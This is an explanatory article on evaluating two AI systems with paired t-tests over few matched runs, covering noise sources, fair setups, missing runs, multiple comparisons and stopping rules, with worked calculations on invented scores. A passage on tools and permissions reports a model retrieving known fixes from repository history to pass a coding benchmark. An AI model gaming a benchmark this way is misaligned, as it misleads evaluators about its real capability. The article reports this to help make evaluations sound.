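# Comparing two AI systems on matched scenarios and trials: paired t-tests with few runs

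## Systems, scenarios, trials and the scores they produce

In a matched comparison, evaluators run two AI systems on the same test situations, several times each, and examine the differences between paired scores. They usually analyze these differences with a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the individual differences vary. Developers make such comparisons to choose between two language models or to find out whether a new prompt has improved a product. Each run takes time and money, so the number of repetitions is often small, sometimes ten or fewer.

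A comparison of this kind can support the claim that one system scores higher on average, but not that it is reliable, meaning that it succeeds consistently when someone runs it again. A system with an average success rate of 80% may succeed on 80% of its runs at every task, or it may always succeed at 80% of the tasks and never at the rest. The difference matters to someone who depends on the system for one particular task.

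### What counts as a run

A *system* is a language model together with its prompts, tools, settings and the control code that connects them, all tested as one unit. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the model and its harness (the control code) working together. Two systems that share a model can still perform quite differently, because the parts around the model can also have a large effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of a coding agent's configuration across four scientific tasks. The information they gave the agent had a larger effect than the size of its model.

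A *scenario* is one task or situation with a fixed starting state, which the evaluator gives to both systems. A *trial* is one of several repetitions of a scenario, and its number is the *trial index*. A *run* is one execution of one system on one scenario in one trial. A *full pass* is one run of a system on each scenario in a benchmark. A *matched pair* is two runs, one from each system, with the same scenario and trial index. The *paired difference* is the first system's score minus the second's within a matched pair.

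Other authors use these words differently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a scenario as a set of tools plus a starting state, and each scenario holds many tasks, called instances. "Run" is more confusing because Wiedmann and colleagues use it for one execution on one task, while *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses it for a full pass over 500 programming tasks.

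The phrase "we ran each system ten times" can describe very different experiments. It may mean ten matched pairs, which take twenty runs in total. It may mean ten runs per system with no pairs, if the two systems faced different scenarios. Or it may mean ten full passes through a benchmark, which is 50 runs per system if the benchmark has five scenarios and 5,000 if it has 500.

The table below shows invented scores for two systems, X and Y, in two trials of each of five scenarios. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

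| Scenario | X, trial 1 | X, trial 2 | Y, trial 1 | Y, trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| 2 | 55 | 61 | 52 | 55 |
| 3 | 90 | 88 | 91 | 87 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 28 | 32 |
| 5 | 67 | 63 | 66 | 64 |

Each system completed ten runs over two full passes, giving ten matched pairs. The scores in the first pair are 82 and 74, a difference of 8. Over all ten runs, X averages 67.0 and Y averages 62.1, so X leads by 4.9 points.

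### Why the same system gets different scores

System X scored 82 and then 78 on scenario 1, although the scenario had not changed. Real systems vary like this for several reasons, and the first is how a language model produces text. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, so the output is repeatable if the model, input text, decoding settings, numerical environment and generator state all stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Setting the *seed*, the number that starts the generator, controls only the generator state, and giving two different systems the same seed raises further problems.

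*Temperature* controls how far the draws stray from the most probable token. At temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token, so two runs with the same input should produce identical text, but often they do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to an open-weight model at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

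The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical change can reverse their ranking. Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, and with these all 1,000 answers were identical. In a timing test on a smaller model, the better version of the routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Customers who reach a model through a provider's interface usually can't choose to use such routines.

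How much variation remains at temperature 0 depends on the model. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times to two commercial models at that setting, and the rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call, but OpenAI's reasoning models accepted the request without an error message and kept sampling as before.

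Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce noise, even when it makes a system's answers repeatable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true-or-false test in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance was above one half, and always incorrectly if its chance was below. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, so the total for a single answer is unchanged. This leaves the evaluator worse off, because repeating a question can average away noise within questions but not differences between them. Temperature 0 may also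 change how well the system performs. In the ten-pass study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Tools and environments add variation that no seed controls. A web page may change between two runs, a database row may get a new value, or a request may time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how large such effects can be. Its engineers ran one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, under six allowances of computing resources. From the tightest allowance to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Under the tightest limits, a brief memory spike could make the platform kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The engineers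 also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure this.

The last source of variation is the grader, the procedure that turns a finished run into a score. A program that checks whether the code passes its tests will normally give the same verdict each time, but a language model acting as judge may score the same output differently. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

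An evaluator can't assume in advance whether scores will vary more between trials or between scenarios. *EVA-Bench* (2026) estimated the sources of variance in tests of voice agents. It covered four system configurations and 213 scenarios, with five trials per scenario, and a judge scored each trial three times. Differences between trials were the largest source of variance, at 40–80% of the total for metrics that relied on a judge, and they exceeded the differences between scenarios on all nine metrics. In the invented table, scores vary more between scenarios. X's average on a scenario ranges from 43 to 89, while its two trials of the same scenario are never more than 6 points apart.

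### Single answers and agents

The effect of a different token depends on how the system uses the model's output. If the system produces a single answer, a different token may change only the wording, as with most of the 80 answers about Feynman, but it can also change the answer itself. An agent is a system that runs in a loop. It turns the model's output into an action, such as a search or a file edit, adds the result to the model's input and generates again. An early difference therefore changes the model's input at every later step.

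In one such case, Bjarnason and colleagues asked a coding agent twice, at temperature 0, to make the same small change to the web framework Django. The two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, but at token 94 one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right location and completed the task, so the two runs differed as much as a pass-or-fail score allows.

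This case is probably not unusual. Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration of their agent five times on each task, with a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes. In 42% of configurations, the agent submitted an answer before time ran out in some of the five runs but not in others.

### The statistical terms

Miller treats each score as the average the system would reach over endless repetitions of the same question, plus a random remainder. X's true average on scenario 1 may well be near 80, but two trials are too few to estimate it precisely.

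The *mean* is the average. The *standard deviation* measures how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. For X's ten scores it is about 17 points, mostly because some scenarios are harder than others. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimated average and the true one. For independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many.

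A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here usually that the two systems have the same true average. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate when there is plenty of data, and more when there are few observations.

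A test can find a difference where none exists, which is a *false positive*, or miss a real one. An evaluator who accepts any p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a difference will get a false positive in about 5% of comparisons between equally good systems, provided that the test's assumptions hold. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) warns that when a benchmark has few questions, small differences "will likely go undetected".

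*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that tested a difference may be lower still, because a paper could qualify by reporting error bars alone. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Error bars have since become more common in developers' announcements, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026), but nearly all of them show one standard error to either side, often without a label. A bar of that width has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but many readers think it is nearly certain to.

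## What to hold equal, and what to decide before the runs

A paired t-test measures error due to chance, so it can't detect a condition that favors one system on every run. Suppose a tighter memory limit had lowered system Y's score by five points on each of its ten runs in the invented table. With equal limits, X would have trailed by 0.1 points instead of leading by 4.9. The differences would vary by the same amount in both cases, so the test would not reveal the problem, and extra runs would make the false lead look more certain.

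A faulty setup can also hide a real difference. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a benchmark in which agents fetch trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models had each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model had scored 96.8. The scaffold (the control code around the model) retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer itself, so the model decided almost nothing. The scorer checked only the form of a submission and gave invented records the same 0.987 as correct ones. Eight models had been indistinguishable, and more runs under the old scaffold would not have separated them. With both faults corrected, their scores ranged from 0.974 down to 0.

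### What must match within a pair

Both systems must start from the same state, and a shared scenario name doesn't guarantee this. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned comparison in which one system would have received the original code repository and the other a transformed copy. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid even though the task had the same label for both. Files or database entries left over from an earlier run cause the same problem, so it is safest to rebuild the environment before every run.

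The two systems also need the same tools and permissions. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor hid the repositories' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus led whenever both models had the same permissions, but an evaluator who restricted only Opus would have put Composer ahead, by 74.7% to 73.0%.

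The limits on tokens, time, memory and retries should also be equal, although equal limits can still favor one system. On one Terminal-Bench task, Anthropic observed that some models start by installing many data-science packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others implement the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Tight limits therefore favor systems that need few resources, and generous limits favor systems that use the extra resources. The evaluator has to choose the limit that suits the intended use, and report it.

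Using the same grader for both systems is necessary but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced an error in tests on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests by changing a database. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database to the correct solution and leaves it there. Chen's evaluation code then scored each run again, so it often scored the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting the error over 4,320 runs cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

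Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the comparison. Jarmak's list covers the versions of the model, prompts, decoding settings, task files, tools, control code and grader. It should also include incidental settings, such as the order of the tools in the prompt or a program's hash seed. If a provider doesn't offer a fixed model version, the evaluator should at least record the dates of the runs.

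### Interleaving and blind grading

A hosted model's performance can vary over time even when its version doesn't change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. From peak to trough, the combined cycles spanned 14% of the scale, nearly three times X's lead in the invented table, but each of the six overlapping cycles had an amplitude of only about 1.5% of the scale. The study covered one model and one problem, and its proposed explanation, server load, remains a hypothesis.

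The difference between two systems can also shift from one date to another. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, compared a model at two levels of reasoning effort on four dates, and the gap in accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Some of that range may be sampling error. Their main experiment avoids comparing across dates by sending the two requests in each pair one after the other. A coin toss decides which goes first, and each request includes a random identifier so that the service can't reuse a stored answer.

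When runs are interleaved this way, a slow server or an unannounced update affects both systems about equally, provided they share that server or model. If X and Y come from different companies, an update at one company affects only one system, and interleaving can't cancel the effect. Anthropic recommends running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days, which at least keeps a temporary problem from determining the result.

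A model's output can change between runs without drift. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers sent 100 ranking requests to a model acting as judge and repeated them, unchanged, at least 24 hours later. The model returned a different ranking for 22 of them. The researchers first called this overnight drift, but in a follow-up the median rate of full agreement was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days, so the changes came from noise in the judge's output. Interleaving still takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason to wait for proof of drift before doing it.

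In blind grading, the grader doesn't know which system produced an output. The evaluator removes names, shuffles the outputs and, if the grader sees two answers side by side, randomizes which comes first. This helps with human graders but only partly with language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists known biases of these judges toward longer or more confident answers, certain positions and their own output. Shuffling addresses the position bias, but a judge that can't see names can still favor longer or more confident answers.

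Arawjo also found that statistical tests on raw judge scores give too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The proposed remedy is to have people grade a random subset and use their scores to correct the judge's. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels for this. Ten matched pairs produce only twenty outputs, so having people grade them all may be simpler.

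### When equal conditions are themselves disputed

Suppose X is an agent that plans, uses tools and revises its work, while Y answers in a single model call. There are at least three defensible ways to treat them equally.

The evaluator could give each system one attempt per scenario, which is easy to enforce and shows what a user gets from asking once. However, an agent may make dozens of model calls in one attempt, and extra calls alone can raise a score. If a single call succeeds 60% of the time, at least one of two independent calls succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). Jarmak gives the general formula and notes that real attempts are correlated, which changes the size of the gain.

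Equalizing compute deals with this objection by letting the simple system retry until it has used about as much compute as the agent. This answers the researcher's question of whether the agent's design adds anything beyond the extra compute. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested three published coding agents against simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One baseline called the model up to five times, raising the temperature slightly each time, until the code passed the example tests. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third cost over 50 times more.

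That result depends on having example tests, which the system uses to decide when to try again. Many real tasks offer no such signal, and triggering retries with the evaluator's hidden answer key gives the simple system help it wouldn't have in use. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that planning and reflection may help on harder programming tasks. The unit of spending is open to dispute too, and they suggest measures such as compute for research on models and dollars for someone choosing a product.

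The remaining option is to give each system its normal setup, with the tools, prompts and settings its developers recommend. This is the right comparison for a buyer, who will use the whole product. It also avoids running both models in a scaffold that happens to suit one of them. On τ-bench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching among the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds changed the same model's average reward by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models. Specialized scaffolds don't always do better, though. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, mostly uses two general scaffolds. Its earlier tests indicated that products such as Claude Code and Codex probably don't do much better than these, although critics have objected that they should.

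With normal setups, the evaluator can credit a lead only to the system as a whole, not to the model alone. The lead may also reflect unequal preparation, if one team tried hundreds of prompts and the other used its defaults. Jarmak recommends reporting the number of configurations each side tried, separately from the cost of running the final system. Whichever condition the evaluator chooses, they will often learn more by adding a cheap third system, such as a single call with one retry, than by arguing further about fairness.

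### Failed and missing runs

Suppose Y crashes in trial 1 of scenario 4, where it would have scored 28. Dropping the pair leaves nine differences with an average of 4.1, which estimates how the systems compare when both finish. Scoring the crash as 0 increases X's lead to 7.7, which estimates what users would experience, crashes included. If the evaluator reruns Y and it scores 28, the average is the original 4.9, which estimates how the systems would compare if neither ever crashed. If the evaluator assumes only that the missing score lies between 0 and 100, the average difference could be anywhere from −2.3 to 7.7.

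How to treat a failed run depends on why it failed. A crash is part of Y's performance if Y filled the memory through its own actions, but not if the evaluator's server lost power. Some cases are harder to classify. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) excluded runs with either interface errors or refusals, but a refusal is something the model does, and a user would have to deal with it.

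Dropping failed runs usually inflates a system's score, because runs tend to fail on the harder tasks. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under its tightest memory limit would have failed anyway. The average over completed runs can also move in a misleading direction. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents with small and medium models more time, more runs finished but their average score fell. The extra time may have let the agents complete poor solutions that would otherwise have received no score.

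Whole tasks can be missing too. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on the other 23 results, each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, which is wider than many published differences between models.

Selective reruns are worse than missing data because they leave no trace in the final table. An evaluator who reruns only the failures and keeps the second result gives the system a hidden retry, which makes a true success rate of 60% look like 84%. This can happen innocently, when the evaluator investigates a surprising failure more closely than a surprising success. To prevent selective reruns, the evaluator should list in advance the errors that count as infrastructure failures and apply the list to both systems. When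 such an error occurs, rerunning both halves of the pair keeps them close together in time. The report should give the number of reruns for each system.

### Choices made after seeing the scores

In the invented data, the two systems tie on average in scenarios 3 and 5. After seeing the scores, an evaluator could drop these scenarios as uninformative, which may sound sensible but raises X's average lead from 4.9 to 8.2. Re-pairing the trials within a scenario is harder to notice because the average lead stays at 4.9, but it changes the scatter of the differences and therefore the p-value.

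Exclusions are legitimate if the rule for making them doesn't depend on the scores. Jarmak was testing the effect of a search tool and found a task on which the agent took 41 turns without using the tool once. Such a task can't show whether the tool helps. But the rule for removing it must be based on tool use, and the evaluator must set it before looking at the outcomes.

Picking the best of several settings also creates an advantage out of noise. If five settings of X are equally good, and their measured averages have independent, roughly normal errors, the highest average will be about 1.2 standard errors above the true value on average. In one of Jarmak's own tests, one configuration led another by 0.054, mainly because it led by 0.300 on a single task. After three repetitions of every task, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero. An evaluator who has tuned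 a system on some scenarios should therefore make the final comparison on new ones.

The same applies to the choice of analysis. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes a test in which language models analyzed data from simulated experiments where the treatment had no effect. Each model tried different statistical adjustments over ten rounds and saw the p-value each time. The false-positive rate rose from the expected 5% to between 9.6% and 12.5%, depending on the model. When each adjustment had to be fixed before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

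Testing many things at once has a similar effect. If an evaluator runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and no real difference exists in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Comparing the systems on four metrics in each of five scenarios already takes twenty tests. Tests on the same runs aren't independent, so the figure will differ, but it will usually be well above 5%.

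The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less strict and gives the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, *m*. If it is below that threshold, the evaluator compares the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), then 0.05/(*m* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Suppose that five metrics give these results:

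| p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | significant |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | significant |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | not significant; stop |
| 0.030 | – | not significant |
| 0.200 | – | not significant |

Without correction, four of the five would count as significant. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 would accept only one.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests are related. If *k* of the *m* null hypotheses are true, the procedure has rejected at most *m* − *k* hypotheses by the time it reaches the first true one, so the threshold there is at most 0.05/*k*. Each of the *k* p-values has at most a 0.05/*k* chance of falling below 0.05/*k*, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. This works only if *m* includes every test the evaluator ran, not just those in the report. The correction makes real differences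 harder to detect, but an evaluator can avoid most of this loss by naming one main metric beforehand and treating the others as exploratory.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

An evaluator who gets p = 0.08 from ten pairs, then runs a few more and tests again, is more likely to get a low p-value by chance. Each extra test is another opportunity for one to occur, and the evaluator stops as soon as it does. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding runs in this way as a legitimate way to increase power.

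Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated testing affects false positives when two treatments are equally good and each test is run at the 5% level after equal numbers of new patients. Testing five times raises the chance of a false positive to 14%, and testing ten times raises it to 19%. Five independent tests would raise it to 23%, but the increase is smaller here because each test reuses the earlier data. Checking after every observation raises the chance much more. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated this with results from poker-playing agents, adjusted so that the true effect was zero. Stopping at the first favorable result within 5,000 hands produced a false claim in 61% of cases, half of them within about 59 hands.

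Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. For five looks, the threshold is 0.0158. Pocock applied this rule to data from a lymphoma trial, where the fifth and last look gave a p-value below 0.05 but above 0.0158. The result would have been significant in a single planned test, but under the five-look rule it was "interesting but inconclusive".

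Other methods allow the evaluator to stop at any time. Zhang, Zhang and Liu use one based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets a fixed fraction of their current wealth on the first system winning each pair. If the systems are equally good, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. Reaching 20 dollars therefore counts as evidence at the 5% level, whenever it happens. A gambler who always bets half needs eight straight wins to get there (1.5⁸ ≈ 26), which is most of a ten-pair comparison. The method also ignores the size of each win.

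*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method in which the evaluator keeps running trials until the estimate is precise enough, whichever system is ahead. The method assumes that the model doesn't drift during the trials, and it doesn't guarantee a 5% false-positive rate.

With about ten pairs, the simplest rule is to fix the number of pairs beforehand, based on the smallest difference worth detecting, and to test once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the evaluator could plan two looks, one after each full pass, and use Pocock's two-look threshold of 0.0294 at both. That threshold assumes that the variance is known, so it is approximate with only five pairs at the first look.

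## The paired t-test, step by step

A paired t-test uses only the differences within the matched pairs. LibreTexts' *Paired t–Test*, a textbook chapter, describes it as a one-sample t-test of whether the mean difference is zero. The test therefore assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal (bell-shaped). The scores themselves needn't be normal, and one system's scores may be more spread out than the other's.

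Even ten pairs can take a lot of computing. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), each comparison of two prompts used ten matched pairs of runs, and in each run an agent searched for 250 iterations.

### The calculation

With *n* matched pairs, the test has six steps. The numbers come from the invented table, where *n* is 10.

1. Subtract Y's score from X's in each pair. The differences are 8, 6, 3, 6, −1, 1, 12, 14, 1 and −1.
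2. Average them. They add up to 49, so the mean is 4.9.
3. Find their standard deviation, *s*. Subtract 4.9 from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives 248.9. Divide by *n* − 1 = 9 to get the variance, 27.66, and take the square root: *s* = 5.26.
4. Divide *s* by √*n* to get the standard error: 5.26/√10 = 1.66.
5. Divide the mean by the standard error: *t* = 4.9/1.66 = 2.95.
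6. Compare *t* with Student's t distribution on *n* − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level the cut-off is 2.262 in either direction. The result is beyond it, and the p-value is about 0.016.

The *degrees of freedom* are the number of deviations in step 3 that can vary freely. Deviations from a sample's own mean always add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth. The differences lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so dividing by 10 would underestimate the variance on average, and dividing by 9 corrects this.

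The same numbers give a 95% confidence interval for X's true lead. Multiplying the standard error by 2.262 gives 3.8, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 8.7 points. It excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, but it also shows the range of plausible values for the lead.

These results are provisional because they assume the ten pairs are independent. Each scenario supplies two of the pairs, so that assumption still has to be checked. *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of error recovery in AI agents, averaged the runs of each task before pairing them, to avoid counting repeats as independent evidence.

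### Why the cut-off is 2.262 and not 1.96

If the evaluator knew the true standard deviation of the differences, the cut-off would be 1.96, from the normal curve. But they have only the estimate *s*, which with ten pairs falls below 61% of the true value in about one sample in twenty. A small *s* makes *t* large even when the mean difference is unremarkable, so extreme values of *t* occur more often than they would under the normal curve.

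Student's t distribution allows for this. Its tails are heavier when there are fewer pairs, and Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives cut-offs of 2.262 for ten pairs, 2.776 for five and 4.303 for three. An evaluator who used 1.96 regardless would get false positives in about 8% of comparisons with ten pairs and 12% with five, instead of the intended 5%.

This correction determines whether the lead in one of Jarmak's comparisons is significant. The lead had shrunk from 0.054 to 0.0035 when the configuration was rerun. Jarmak averaged the three repeats of each task and tested the five paired differences, which gave *t* = 2.41. The normal curve would give a p-value of 0.016, making the lead significant. The t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

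Student derived the distribution in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) for experiments that are too costly to repeat often. Student was the pen name of William Sealy Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin. The paper's first example has ten patients who each took two sleeping drugs. Student also showed that the normal curve can give "a false feeling of security" with ten observations. For a mean 1.3 standard deviations above zero, the curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean is positive, while the real odds are about 550 to 1.

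In that first example, each patient's figure was an average of three to six measurements, as Zabell (2008) points out in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*. Averages of six vary less than averages of three, so the figures had no common standard deviation for *s* to estimate. An evaluator who averages three trials on some scenarios and six on others has the same problem.

### The same scores without the pairing

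Suppose the evaluator ignores the pairs and treats X's ten scores and Y's ten as separate groups. The lead is still 4.9 points, but the uncertainty now comes from the spread of each system's scores. The variance is 298.0 for X and 437.2 for Y. Dividing each by ten gives the variance of each average, and for separate groups these add up to 29.8 + 43.7 = 73.5. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 8.57.

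| | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Standard error | 1.66 | 8.57 |
| *t* | 2.95 | 0.57 |
| Degrees of freedom | 9 | 18 |
| p-value | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| 95% interval | 1.1 to 8.7 | −13.1 to 22.9 |

An unpaired analysis of the same twenty scores shows almost no evidence of a difference. Readers make a similar mistake when they compare two error bars by eye. X's average is 67.0 with a standard error of 5.5, and Y's is 62.1 with a standard error of 6.6, so bars of one standard error overlap for most of their length. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, says that people who see such an overlap commonly conclude that the data can't show which model is better, and that they are usually wrong. In its example, one model's error is lower by 0.1 on every one of 1,000 test cases. Each model's average could have a standard error as large as 0.5,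 yet there would be hardly any doubt about which model was better.

### Where the gain comes from

In the first trial of scenario 4, X scored 40 and Y scored 28. X's score is 27 points below its average of 67.0, and Y's is 34.1 points below its average of 62.1. Both deviations are large because the scenario is hard for both systems. The paired difference is 12, only 7.1 points from the mean difference of 4.9, because subtraction cancels most of the shared difficulty.

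If *x* and *y* are the two deviations in a pair, the deviation of the difference is *x* − *y*, and its square is *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*. Averaging over all pairs gives the general formula:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The last term contains the *covariance*, the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when both systems tend to score above their averages on the same scenarios and below them on the others. In the invented data, the squared deviations add up to 2,682.0 for X and 3,934.9 for Y, and the products add up to 3,184.0. 2,682.0 + 3,934.9 − 2 × 3,184.0 = 248.9, the same total as in step 3. The unpaired analysis leaves out the last term, so it counts differences in difficulty between scenarios as uncertainty about the lead.

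Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, *r*, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.98 here. When both systems' scores have the same variance σ², the variance of a difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*), compared with 2σ² for uncorrelated scores. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. *Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* uses this factor to measure the efficiency of matching.

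In Miller's example, two language models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing is said to reduce the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. This appears to be an arithmetic error. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, a reduction of half.

At a correlation of 0.98, pairing would reduce the variance by a factor of about 50 if both systems' scores were equally spread out. In the invented data, the variance falls from 735.2 to 27.7, a factor of 27, because Y's scores have a standard deviation of 20.9 and X's have one of 17.3. Y falls further behind on the hardest scenario, so the differences would vary even if the correlation were perfect. This difference in spread accounts for about half of the remaining variance. Without pairing, the evaluator would still need about 266 runs of each system, instead of ten,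 to reach the same standard error.

Real data often show a smaller gain. In a LibreTexts comparison of horseshoe crab counts on 25 beaches in two successive years, pairing by beach lowers the p-value from 0.110 to 0.045. The gain is larger in Student's drug example, where the ten patients slept an average of 1.58 hours longer with the second drug than with the first. Pairing by patient lowers the p-value from about 0.08 to about 0.003. Student suggested that the differences varied so little because a patient tended to react similarly to both drugs. The correlation between the patients' results on the two drugs is about 0.8.

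Run-to-run noise limits how much pairing can help. In Miller's derivation, the covariance comes only from the systems' true averages on each question, because the random remainders of two different models are unrelated. Subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels the shared difficulty but leaves the noise of both systems in the difference. If noise makes up 60% of each system's variance, the correlation can't exceed 0.4, even if the same scenarios are hard for both. Noise shares of 40–80%, as in the voice-agent tests of EVA-Bench, would cap the correlation between 0.6 and 0.2.

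The correlation can also be negative, for example if X does well on the scenarios where Y does badly. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one because the unpaired test would understate how much the lead depends on the choice of scenarios.

Two published averages are not enough to run a paired t-test, as Jarmak notes, so the evaluator should keep the score of every run with its scenario and trial index. Miller also recommends publishing the correlation between the paired scores. A reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the two standard errors (5.46 and 6.61) and the correlation (0.98): √(5.46² + 6.61² − 2 × 5.46 × 6.61 × 0.98) = 1.66.

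### What pairing costs

Pairing reduces the degrees of freedom. The unpaired test estimates the spread from both groups, each with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, for a total of 2*n* − 2. The paired test uses a single set of *n* differences, so it has only *n* − 1. Fewer degrees of freedom raise the cut-off, which makes the interval wider if pairing does little to reduce the standard error.

When both systems' scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*), but it also replaces the unpaired cut-off with the larger paired one. The paired interval is therefore typically narrower only if *r* exceeds 1 − (unpaired cut-off/paired cut-off)². For ten pairs, this threshold is 1 − (2.101/2.262)², or about 0.14.

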